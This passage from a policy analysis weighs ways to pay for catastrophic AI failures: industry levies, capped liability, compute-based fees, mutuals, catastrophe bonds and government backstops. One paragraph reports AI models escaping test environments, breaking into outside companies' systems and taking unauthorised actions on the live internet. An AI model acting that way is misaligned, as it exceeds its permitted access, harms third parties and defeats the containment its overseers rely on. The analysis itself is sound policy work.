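The scheme also depends on courts finding developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make this easier by imposing strict liability for catastrophic harm on developers of the most advanced models, treating their work as an ultra-hazardous activity. Contracts can still limit what business customers recover. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to twelve months of the customer's fees. If courts enforced such a limit after a faulty model had shut down thousands of companies, the damages shared among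 rival developers would exclude most of those companies' losses.

### Capped liability and a fee on training

Before the AIUC report, Trout had made two proposals of his own, one for losses that insurers can cover and one for losses they cannot. The first, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), follows nuclear law. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophe, up to a cap, even if it had not been careless, and it would have to carry insurance. The rule would apply to events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these events by the sum involved, the type of technical failure or the infrastructure affected.

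Under this scheme, each developer pays the premium its insurer sets instead of a levy. It owes nothing for a rival's disaster unless the developers choose to insure each other through a mutual. If several developers fail together, the insurers still have to pay, but the same few insurers may face claims on all their AI policies at once.

Trout wants the cap well above what a developer could pay from its own assets. He suggests that raising it much beyond $200 billion would make developers do less AI work without making them more careful. But a later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. With a $200 billion cap, nine-tenths of the liability could be uninsured, and victims would again depend on the developer's assets.

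Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government promise to cover losses that no insurer would take on and charge developers for the promise. A developer would owe a fee each time it trained a model above a certain size. He measures size by "effective compute", the number of calculations in the training run multiplied by a factor for how efficient the methods are, which a government agency would estimate.

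The government would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster and survey experts on how likely a model of a given size is to cause it. In the simplest version, the fee would be the probability multiplied by the cost. If the experts put the chance of a $500 billion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the developer would pay $50 million for that training run.

Trout wants developers to answer the survey too, because they know most about their own models. But they would gain by playing down the danger, so he would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays respondents more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. In theory, someone who expects most others to be honest earns the most by also being honest. Most respondents would be independent experts, and the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout acknowledges that the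 scoring method needs more testing.

Trout recommends spending the fees on public programmes, including safety research, rather than on a fund for victims. The government would add more money to projects that many developers support. If every developer stopped training after a disaster and the fees raised nothing, victims would still have the government's promise to pay them, because that promise does not depend on the fees, but taxpayers would bear the whole loss.

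### A reserve for each sector

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) proposes compulsory "guarantee schemes" modelled on deposit insurance and similar funds in finance. Its main focus is people who cannot win compensation in court, either because nobody could have foreseen what the AI system did or because the case would cost too much, rather than catastrophes. These people could claim from the fund, but would give up the right to sue if they accepted an award.

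The AI industry would pay in advance, without help from users or taxpayers. Each sector, such as health care or finance, would have its own scheme. Contributions would reflect the damages that victims in that sector might win in court, and riskier firms would pay more.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi preferred advance funding because the money is available when a crisis comes, whereas assessments after the event fall on contributors who are already in trouble. They saw little need for assessments even as a supplement, because a crisis large enough to empty a fund seemed "a highly remote possibility". They added that this might change, and their view is harder to defend now that many businesses depend on the same few models. Without assessments, a new fund that faced a large failure in its fifth year would have no second source of money.

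Separate schemes for each sector are also poorly suited to today's AI. If hospitals, banks and car companies all used the same faulty model, three funds would receive claims at once and turn to the same developer for more money. A single fund could at least use what it had collected from other sectors. Erdélyi and Erdélyi accept that sector schemes are less stable, but they value rules that fit each industry and do not want one sector to pay for another's losses.

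| Proposal | What sets a developer's payment | When developers pay | When victims can claim | If several developers fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC's mutual and backstop | Left open | Left open | After a catastrophe | Government covers losses above the industry's layer |
| CSIS | Left open | After the event, above private cover | Once an official certifies the event | Unclear who fills a gap in the industry's layer |
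| Friedman | Risk score | After the event | When damages exceed what the firm at fault can pay, or another trigger | Remaining firms owe more |
| Trout's capped liability | Insurance premium | Before | After an event that meets the legal definition | Insurers pay up to their limits |
| Trout's fee | Effective compute and surveyed risk | Before each large training run | After a disaster that insurers cannot cover | Government pays |
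| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | Likely damages in the sector, adjusted for risk | Before | When a lawsuit is uncertain or too costly | Reserve pays until it runs out |

### Tokens, compute, revenue or agents

Nuclear reactors are easy to count and cannot be moved to another country, whereas any unit that an AI levy might use is harder to count, easier to move, or both.

| Unit | Who can measure it | How a developer could pay less | What happens if the work moves abroad |
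|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Whoever runs the model | Divide text into fewer, longer tokens | Foreign providers have to report their own use |
| Training compute | The developer and its data centre | Split one large training run into several | The regulator may not know about the run |
| Revenue | Accountants and tax authorities | Sell AI as part of a larger product | The levy can still apply to domestic sales |
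| Agents | The operator, if it keeps a count | Combine several agents into one | Domestic authorities may be unable to count them |

Providers already bill by the token, but tokens are not a uniform unit because each developer decides how its models divide text. If one model turns a document into 1,000 tokens and another turns it into 1,300, the second developer pays 30% more under a per-token levy for the same work. When a customer downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the developer may not know how many tokens it uses.

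A fee on training compute is harder to evade when the training run needs a very large data centre, because the run is harder to hide. But a developer could train the model abroad and sell it at home, so the fee would have to apply to bringing a model to market as well as to training it. Even then, the fee depends on the agency's estimate of how efficient the training methods are. If the agency misses an improvement, a developer could pay less for a more capable model than for an older one.

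A levy on training compute could also raise money when a levy on use raised nothing, because a developer that withdrew a faulty model might immediately train a replacement and owe another fee. If the developer only corrected the old model, it might owe very little. Either way, income would be irregular because it would come from a few large training runs.

Friedman's formula also includes a model's parameter count, which is a poor guide to danger. He warns that a rule that covers only models above a fixed parameter count could soon miss dangerous ones, as developers learn to do more with smaller models. A levy based on parameter count would have the same problem.

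Revenue is the best guide to who can pay, and governments already use it to decide which developers a law should cover. According to CSIS, a draft federal bill from June 2026 defines large developers as those that build cutting-edge models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A charge on sales to domestic customers would also cover companies that trained their models abroad. The main weakness of charging by revenue is that revenue can be a very poor measure of risk. A company that gives away a powerful model would owe nothing, and one that includes AI in its office software could attribute most of the price to the other software.

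Agents are the weakest choice of unit, because the law would first have to define what counts as one agent. For post-event assessments, the previous year's domestic revenue looks the most practical of the four, since developers could not reduce it afterwards by withdrawing. A minimum charge for very large models would cover those that developers give away.

### Moral hazard and Friedman's replies

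Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the cost. A developer might test its models less if it knew that rivals would pay for some of the damage.

Friedman's simplest answer is that rivals should pay nothing until the firm at fault has spent all its assets. As in Shavell's model, the firm would still ignore any damage beyond those assets, so this rule would neither weaken nor improve its incentives.

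He doubts that bankruptcy should always come first. The firm at fault might be best able to repair its model, and a less careful buyer might acquire its staff and technology. He therefore considers other triggers, such as a fixed sum, a percentage of the firm's capacity or an official's decision. The firm could repay its rivals over time, and might lose access to government grants. Japan kept Tepco in business for similar reasons. As with Tepco, the prospect of a rescue could make investors less watchful, especially at the largest developers.

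His second reply is that safer firms would owe less when a rival failed. That requires a good measure of safety, but compute, parameters and revenue mostly measure size. A developer that spent an extra $100 million on testing would owe the same share as before, and one that cancelled its testing would owe less if it also lost some customers. Trout makes a similar complaint about the fees that the American government used to charge reactor owners. The fees depended on a plant's maximum power, so they gave owners no reason to take more care once they had chosen its size.

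Inspections could provide a better measure. The draft federal bill would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier to assess their safety measures every six months. The verifier's findings could then help set the risk scores. According to CSIS, the law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks once chose the agencies that rated their products. CSIS, whose report received funding from the organisation that developed the verifier idea, replies that public licences and bans on verifiers owning shares in the developer would help. These safeguards would not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed verifier.

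Friedman's third reply is that firms would watch each other. Suppose a disaster at one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would leave $60 billion for four equal rivals to pay. Each rival's expected cost is $15 million a year, and monitoring that halved the risk would save each of them $7.5 million. A rival that did all the monitoring itself would therefore receive a quarter of the $30 million total benefit. With 94 rivals it would receive about 1%, so monitoring is more worthwhile for each firm when there are few contributors.

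The nuclear industry offers some evidence that this can work. Members of the mutual that insures nuclear operators' own plants must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout describes how the institute got one utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by telling the utility's board and the regulator that the two had ignored its warnings. The institute had access to the plants, and its warnings carried weight because a regulator could act on them.

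Utilities in different parts of the country also had little to lose by helping each other, while AI developers compete for the same customers. A developer might not want rivals to inspect its newest model, and might suspect them of exaggerating its dangers to delay its release. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from competition law, which would let rivals cooperate but would not make them trust each other. Lawyers may also object to sharing reports with rivals. The AIUC report notes that companies sometimes suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, which would be harder to do if four rivals had copies.

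Friedman argues that any remaining moral hazard could be useful, because firms that fear reckless rivals have more reason to restrain them. But those firms may not be able to do so. Developers already share an interest in preventing a disaster that would turn the public against all of them, yet Friedman finds that they still invest too little in safety. A mutual would have more power if the law required developers to belong and let it refuse to cover careless members.

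### Whether a handful of developers can carry a pool

Friedman and Trout disagree about how often developers would be unable to pay, largely because they have different disasters in mind. Trout asks whether a large developer could pay about $20 billion, the most he thinks insurers could cover. He finds little sign of a problem for the largest companies, since Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. This finding is more credible from Trout, who works for an insurance company, than it would be from an opponent of compulsory cover. Friedman compares AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which cost an estimated $125 billion, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

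A pool helps only with losses that are too large for one developer to pay but small enough for the industry to pay together. Suppose a developer has $50 billion and the whole industry has $500 billion. The developer could pay for a $20 billion disaster alone. If it caused a disaster the size of Katrina, with $125 billion in damage, its rivals would supply the remaining $75 billion. If the disaster were the size of the pandemic, the industry could pay about 3% of the damage, and every developer would be bankrupt.

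The middle range matters a great deal because it includes many failures that would ruin a young company but not the industry. However, the pool would then rely on a few very large firms to pay for smaller ones. The large firms might demand that the smaller ones hold more money or leave the market, and each departure would leave the pool with fewer contributors.

Losing one contributor has a large effect on a small pool. If one of 95 equal contributors to a fixed bill drops out, the others each pay about 1% more, but if one of five drops out, the others each pay 25% more. According to AIUC, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of general-purpose models. If payments were proportional to deployments and all three providers had to stop paying, the remaining developers would owe at least five times their normal shares.

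Several developers could plausibly have the same problem at once. According to CSIS, OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside company during a similar test. The UK's AI Security Institute then reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety tests. None of this caused substantial harm, and a model in a hacking test may behave differently in an ordinary product. Still, models from three developers had misbehaved in similar ways, and after a serious accident a regulator might reasonably suspend all three.

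The contributors' wealth could also fall just when they had to pay. The AIUC report warns that a catastrophic AI failure could cause investors to lose confidence in the whole industry, lowering share prices and tightening credit. A developer that relies on new investment would then struggle to pay an assessment, even if its own models were safe. According to CSIS, Anthropic is reportedly considering using investors' money for future legal settlements. Large technology companies could draw on their other businesses, but part of their wealth consists of data centres that would lose value if demand for AI fell.

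If developers paid in yearly instalments, as reactor owners would, lenders would have to advance the money to compensate victims and judge whether the same few companies could still pay ten years later. Reinsurers and other investors whose wealth does not depend on AI could supply money sooner, if they were willing to commit it before a failure.

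## Insurance pools and catastrophe cover for the same loss

An insurer that covers the $3 billion loss in the example of a million AI units needs the money soon after the failure. Money from companies that depend on the failed fleet may disappear along with the levy income, whereas money from investors with other sources of income will still be available.

### Whose money pays

An ordinary insurer pays claims from premiums and, when those run out, from capital, which is money its owners have put in or left in the business. A car insurer needs fairly little capital because crashes happen at a steady rate, but almost all the money to pay for a fleet-wide fault would have to come from capital.

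Insurers pass part of their largest risks to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. A reinsurer might cover hurricanes in Florida, earthquakes in Japan and a fleet of AI units. These disasters rarely happen in the same year, so the same capital can back all three and the cover costs less. But nobody has set that capital aside for the victims of an AI failure, and a bad hurricane season could use some of it first.

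In an insurance pool like the one for American reactor sites, thirty insurers that each promised $100 million could cover the $3 billion. If one of them failed, the victims would lose a thirtieth of their compensation, unless the contract made the other insurers pay its share.

A mutual of AI developers is much closer to a levy. Suppose five developers each pay in $100 million and promise up to $500 million more after a failure. The mutual could then cover up to $3 billion in losses. If a failure bankrupts two of the five, the mutual can cover only $2 billion, because the two firms whose products failed can't pay the $1 billion they promised. The mutual can reduce this weakness by buying reinsurance from outside the industry.

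Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, favours a mutual for a different reason. He concedes that pooling does little for rare and severe losses, but he wants an insurer with enough at stake to model the risk, inspect its members and pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. Members would pay according to their risk and how much they use AI, and no member would control the board. If developers would not form a mutual, he suggests that the government could make cover compulsory and effectively force insurers to offer it through a joint company.

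Large companies can also insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers its parent. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored this. A captive is a form of advance funding by a single firm, because money already in it could pay claims after the parent's sales stopped. But it brings in no outside money unless it buys reinsurance, and its managers answer to the company they are supposed to check. In his earlier article on regulation by insurance, Trout proposed barring captives of this kind from providing any compulsory cover for AI catastrophes.

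### Cash that waits for a disaster

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors before a disaster happens. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes them for AI. The developer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds to investors and keeps their cash in safe assets. Each year the developer pays the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a disaster of a defined kind happens, the separate company releases some or all of the cash to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that money. Otherwise, they get their money back when the bond ends.

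Whether a catastrophe bond pays victims depends on how its contract defines a disaster, not on whether the developer survives or the investors still have money. The bond could pay when a court awards damages, which is accurate but may take years. It could pay sooner if the trigger were a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. Or it could pay when AI losses across the industry pass a certain total. Nobody would then have to prove which company was at fault, but careful developers would share the cost of a careless developer's failures.

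A bond trigger that pays quickly can be a poor match for the actual loss. If a bond paid out whenever a company withdrew its whole fleet, Cruise's withdrawal would have released all the cash, although few people had been hurt. The CrowdStrike outage would have released nothing, since customers kept the product. AI Frontiers suggests a compromise in which a measurable event moves the cash into escrow and a court ruling on liability releases it. This protects the money, but victims must wait for the ruling.

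Investors may also dislike the timing of their losses. Hurricanes have little effect on share prices, but an AI disaster bad enough to trigger a bond would probably also bring down AI shares, which many investors will own. Anthropic alone expects to be valued at more than $1 trillion when it goes public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. AI Frontiers replies that investors could bet against technology shares at the same time. This might make the bonds easier to sell, but investors would want the coupon to cover the cost of the bet.

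### What $3 billion of cover would cost

In the million-unit example, the expected loss is $60 million a year. Investors who commit $3 billion also want to be paid for the risk of losing it. If they ask for 8% a year on top of the interest their money earns in safe assets, that adds $240 million. The total is $300 million a year, or $300 per unit, which is three times the original levy. In return, the full $3 billion is available from the first day.

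The 8% is an assumption. AI Frontiers also starts from an expected loss of 2% a year, then adds four to six times that amount because investors know so little about the risk. The total is 10% to 14% of the cash, or $300 to $420 per unit-year on $3 billion. Adding roughly two to five times the expected loss instead, as it reports for past catastrophe bonds, would give $180 to $360. These figures are guesses about how investors would price a risk with no history, so they only weakly support the $300.

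If the failure comes after five years, insured owners have paid $1,500 per unit in premiums and the victims receive $3 billion. Owners who paid the levy have spent only $500 per unit, but their fund is $2.5 billion short. If no failure comes, the levy fund still has its savings, whereas the premiums have been spent. Four-fifths of each premium pays investors for keeping their money available.

A levy of $300 would also fill the fund in ten years, so the cover is worth most in the first decade, before a reserve could be large enough. The chance of a failure in that time is about 18%.

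A fund could also buy cover while it saves. Suppose it charges $400 per unit per year. In the first year, $300 buys full cover and $100 goes into the reserve. In the second year, the fund needs only $2.9 billion of cover, which costs $290 per unit, so it can save $110. If nothing goes wrong, the reserve reaches $3 billion in the fifteenth year and the fund can stop buying cover. There is about a 26% chance of a failure before then, in which case the reserve and the cover together pay the whole loss. This example ignores interest and assumes that the price of cover and the size of the fleet stay the same.

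Reinsurance could lower the price. If a reinsurer needed only $1 billion of extra capital because it could also pay claims from its other capital, the same 8% would add $80 million instead of $240 million, and the cover would cost $140 per unit-year. A reinsurer can share capital this way only across risks that are unlikely to cause losses in the same year, so it could not use the same capital to back three fleets that ran the same model.

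A high premium would also drive some owners away before any failure occurred. A $300 charge would remove 15% to 30% of the units under the worked example's demand assumptions. Some of those owners would be right to leave, if their units earned too little to pay for the risk they created.

Investors probably would not supply $3 billion at any of these prices. In a scenario from AI Frontiers, five leading developers pay about $10 million each, which would support $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most a sixth of what the example needs. The market does not yet exist, but according to AI Frontiers it could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if regulators made cover compulsory and investors came to trust the bonds.

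### How governments replaced terrorism insurance

When outside capital leaves, insurers may pool the risk with government backing, as they did for terrorism in Britain. After IRA bombings in London in 1992 and 1993, reinsurers stopped covering British commercial property against terrorism. The government helped insurers set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer. Insurers pass it the terrorism risk on their customers' buildings along with part of the premium. Pool Re saves this money, and the British Treasury has promised to lend to Pool Re if the money runs out.

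Pool Re works much like a per-unit levy, since it charges for many buildings to pay for damage to a few. It is safer than a levy on one AI fleet because a bomb in London does not stop people in Leeds from insuring their offices. Britain has already adapted the scheme to one digital risk by extending it in 2018 to cover physical damage from cyber terrorism.

The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Trout says major construction projects and commercial aviation came to a halt because bank loans often require such insurance. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. Under the Act, each insurer pays the first part of its losses from an attack that the Treasury secretary certifies, and the federal government pays most of the rest. The government charges no premium in advance, but it can recover money afterwards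 through surcharges on commercial insurance policies, including those of businesses far from the attack.

The revenue from a surcharge on so many policies barely depends on whether the AI that failed stays in use. Suppose American businesses pay $300 billion a year for the policies concerned. A 0.1% surcharge would then raise $3 billion in ten years, even if every AI unit in the country had stopped operating. The drawback is unfairness, because a bakery that had never used AI would pay for an AI developer's mistake, much as Japanese households with no connection to Tepco pay for Fukushima through the grid.

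Free cover in advance also gives insurers and their customers little reason to reduce the risk. According to CSIS, the AIUC report describes the American terrorism scheme as a subsidy in practice and cites evidence that it has created moral hazard. CSIS therefore prefers the nuclear arrangement for AI.

### What AI companies could buy in late 2026

The private market offered far less than $3 billion of cover in the autumn of 2026. The German reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy that pays up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. CSIS gives limits of $50 million for AIUC and $25 million for Armilla, a specialist backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. A fleet's owner would need sixty $50 million policies to cover the loss, and all sixty might have to pay for the same fault.

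The largest developers can buy somewhat more. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover, which would pay a tenth of the loss. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that the biggest companies want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". His business benefits from reports of unmet demand, but the low coverage limits support his claim.

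Anthropic gave a similar warning in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, writing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that investors cannot later claim they were misled, and Anthropic's list ran to 93 pages. Its $1.5 billion copyright settlement is better evidence of the limits of insurance, because it is an actual loss that the company's insurance did not fully cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

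Insurers find AI hard to price partly because its losses vary so much. CSIS compares a claim of 812 Canadian dollars over false information from Air Canada's chatbot with a $25 million fraud that used faked video of executives at the engineering firm Arup. Munich Re avoids some of this difficulty by agreeing on a target error rate with the customer and paying when the model does worse. It can test a model before selling the policy, but it can't as easily test how many other customers a fault in that model would reach.

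Insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. Another removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and the third removes it for injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a broader exclusion for any "actual or alleged use" of AI, under which a customer could lose cover because of an accusation alone.

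By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages. But insurers have so far used the exclusions little, according to Bloomberg Law, so they have withdrawn less cover than these numbers suggest. AIG adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically but says it has no current plans to apply the AI exclusion. The insurance broker Marsh has told insurers that if they apply it, Marsh will recommend that its clients look elsewhere.

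Most of these exclusions concern generative AI, so an ordinary policy might still cover a faulty driving system. But Bloomberg Law warns that some definitions extend to "similar automated decision-making systems", which could include a robotaxi.

Insurers are introducing new policies for AI agents as the exclusions spread. The insurer Cowbell plans to sell a separate AI policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 1, 2027. National Law Review reports that the policy will apply when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces unsafe results. It can cover the customer's own costs and claims by other people, including for injury and property damage.

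Such policies can still define their cover narrowly. Bloomberg Law found that some insurers cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If a developer replaced that model with a faulty update, the insurer might argue that it had never agreed to cover the new version. Other policies exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most large language models.

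### Why insurers might fail or leave

An insurer can limit what it promises under an AI policy, but it may have unknowingly promised much more under other policies that neither include nor exclude AI. This is called silent cover. Hindustan Times reports that the broker Aon estimates more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent. Leung and colleagues explain that the same AI loss might look like a cyberattack, professional negligence or a crime, depending on how the customer describes it. A fault in one model could therefore lead to claims under several kinds of policy at once.

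Suppose an insurer has sold ten AI policies with limits of $50 million each, so it knows it could lose $500 million on them. It has also sold ordinary policies with limits of $1 million each to 20,000 businesses, without asking which AI model they used. If 5% of those businesses claim the full amount after the same AI failure, the insurer owes another $1 billion and may run short, even if it had ample capital for the AI policies alone.

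Kevin Kalinich of Aon argues that the insurance industry could survive one very large claim from one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that causes thousands of losses at once. Bond insurers had similar trouble in 2008.

Silent cover is also a risk for customers, because it may turn out not to apply. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. The case was not about AI, but it shows how a company can pay for many policies and learn only in court that none applies. CSIS recommends that insurers state in every policy whether they cover AI, as Lloyd's required for cyber risks from 2019. Clear wording would help insurers measure their exposure, although some would respond by excluding AI.

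An insurer that survives the first failure may refuse to cover a second. It still owes claims under the old policies, but business policies usually last a year, and at renewal the insurer can raise its price or leave. In the example, if investors asked for 16% after a failure instead of 8%, the premium would rise from $300 to $540 per unit-year. Owners would face this increase just as they were trying to bring their units back into service. Investors can also leave the market more easily than payers can leave a compulsory levy.

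Insurance also depends on the fleet in the long run, because the fleet's owners have to pay the premiums and may stop paying when their units stop operating. Outside capital protects the victims of a failure that has already happened, but not those of the next one.

### Are the worries exaggerated?

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that silent cover already applies to AI liability, and they expect policies written for AI to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance also began with small, narrow policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

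Recent events partly support them. Several insurers began selling AI cover in 2025 and 2026 without government help, and few have used their exclusions. If the $16.6 billion refers to yearly premiums, an AI market of that size could absorb the $3 billion loss in the example, at least if many insurers shared it.

CSIS replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, while businesses are adopting AI much faster. It also argues that a data breach usually affects only one company, whereas a fault in a shared model affects many. This overstates the difference, because the CrowdStrike outage, which CSIS itself uses to illustrate the danger of shared models, reached thousands of companies in a few hours. Cyber insurers have already survived shared failures, so their record is more encouraging than CSIS allows.

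The more serious problem with the comparison is scale. Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about chatbots that misquote prices and hiring tools that discriminate. Insurers will see many of these claims and can learn to price them. But the first failure that costs hundreds of billions of dollars would ruin the market before insurers had any data on losses of that kind.

CSIS adds that a federal backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right, since the government would never have to pay. Even then, the promise to pay would have value to companies, as the liability cap does to the owners of nuclear plants.

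### Would insurers make AI safer?

Even if insurers supplied the money, they might do little to prevent the loss. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, draw this lesson from cyber insurance. According to CSIS's summary of their research, insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover, asked shallow questions about security and seldom enforced their own requirements. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the criminals.

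Trout accepts part of this. He describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company. That made lawsuits easier to defend but another attack more likely. He wants laws that require disclosure and make liability clear, so that an insurer can save money only by preventing harm.

Trout thinks the sceptics give up too soon. Cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and insist on measures such as two-step login. He reports that by the 1970s nuclear insurers were estimating one serious incident about every 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while the government's latest estimate was one every 20,000. The insurers had very little data, but they had money at stake and engineers who could visit the plants. It is less clear that insurers could keep up with AI systems that change every few months.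 Trout's work for an AI insurer is also a reason for caution, although he says he finished the research before he joined it.

He also argues that crude premiums would help, because a developer that deployed more units would pay more even if the insurer knew nothing about its precautions. A flat levy has the same effect, and insurance improves on it only if the insurer can observe precautions.

An insurer covering a fleet of cars could require the company to send each software update to 1% of its cars first and wait a few weeks. The insurer might not need to understand the software in detail to do this. If a fault appeared at that stage and caused harm in proportion to the number of cars, the loss would be $30 million instead of $3 billion. An insurer with $3 billion at risk would have a strong reason to require this, though a competitor might win the customer by dropping the requirement.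 A regulator could impose the same rule on everyone.

Investors in a catastrophe bond are less likely to inspect anything themselves. AI Frontiers proposes that independent assessors score each developer's safety practices on a single index, and that developers with worse scores pay a higher coupon. If the index measured safety well, this would reward precautions more directly than a flat levy does. But no such index exists, and investors who had misjudged the risk would find out only when they lost their money.

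Trout, CSIS and the two sceptics all support collecting standardised data on AI incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require this because they do not expect insurers to gather the data on their own.

The table compares the main ways to pay for the $3 billion loss, assuming that someone is willing to sell the cover.

| Arrangement | Speed | Certainty of payment | Cost per unit-year in the example | Incentive to take care | Dependence on the fleet |
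|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-unit levy | Fast only if the reserve is large enough | Low in the early years | $100 before a failure, then $250 to $481 to repay the debt after year five | Weak at a flat rate | High, unless the law fixes each payer's debt before units stop |
| Mutual of developers | Fast from money paid in, slower from promises | Depends on how many members stay solvent | Near $60 on average if members only promise the money, more with reinsurance | Strong if members can inspect each other | High, except for the reinsured part |
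| Insurer pool | Fast if the wording is clear, slow if the insurers dispute the claim | High up to the limit, but insurers may not renew | About $300, less if the capital also covers other risks | Strong if insurers can check precautions | Low for the first failure |
| Catastrophe bond | Fast with a measurable trigger, slow with a court ruling | Cash is in place, but the trigger may miss the loss | $300 to $420 on AI Frontiers' assumptions | Depends on the quality of the safety index | Low for the first failure |
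| Government backstop | Fast if the law already authorises payment | High up to any legal limit | Little in advance, with taxpayers or later surcharges paying afterwards | Weak, unless the government charges for risk | Low, unless the fleet has to repay the government |
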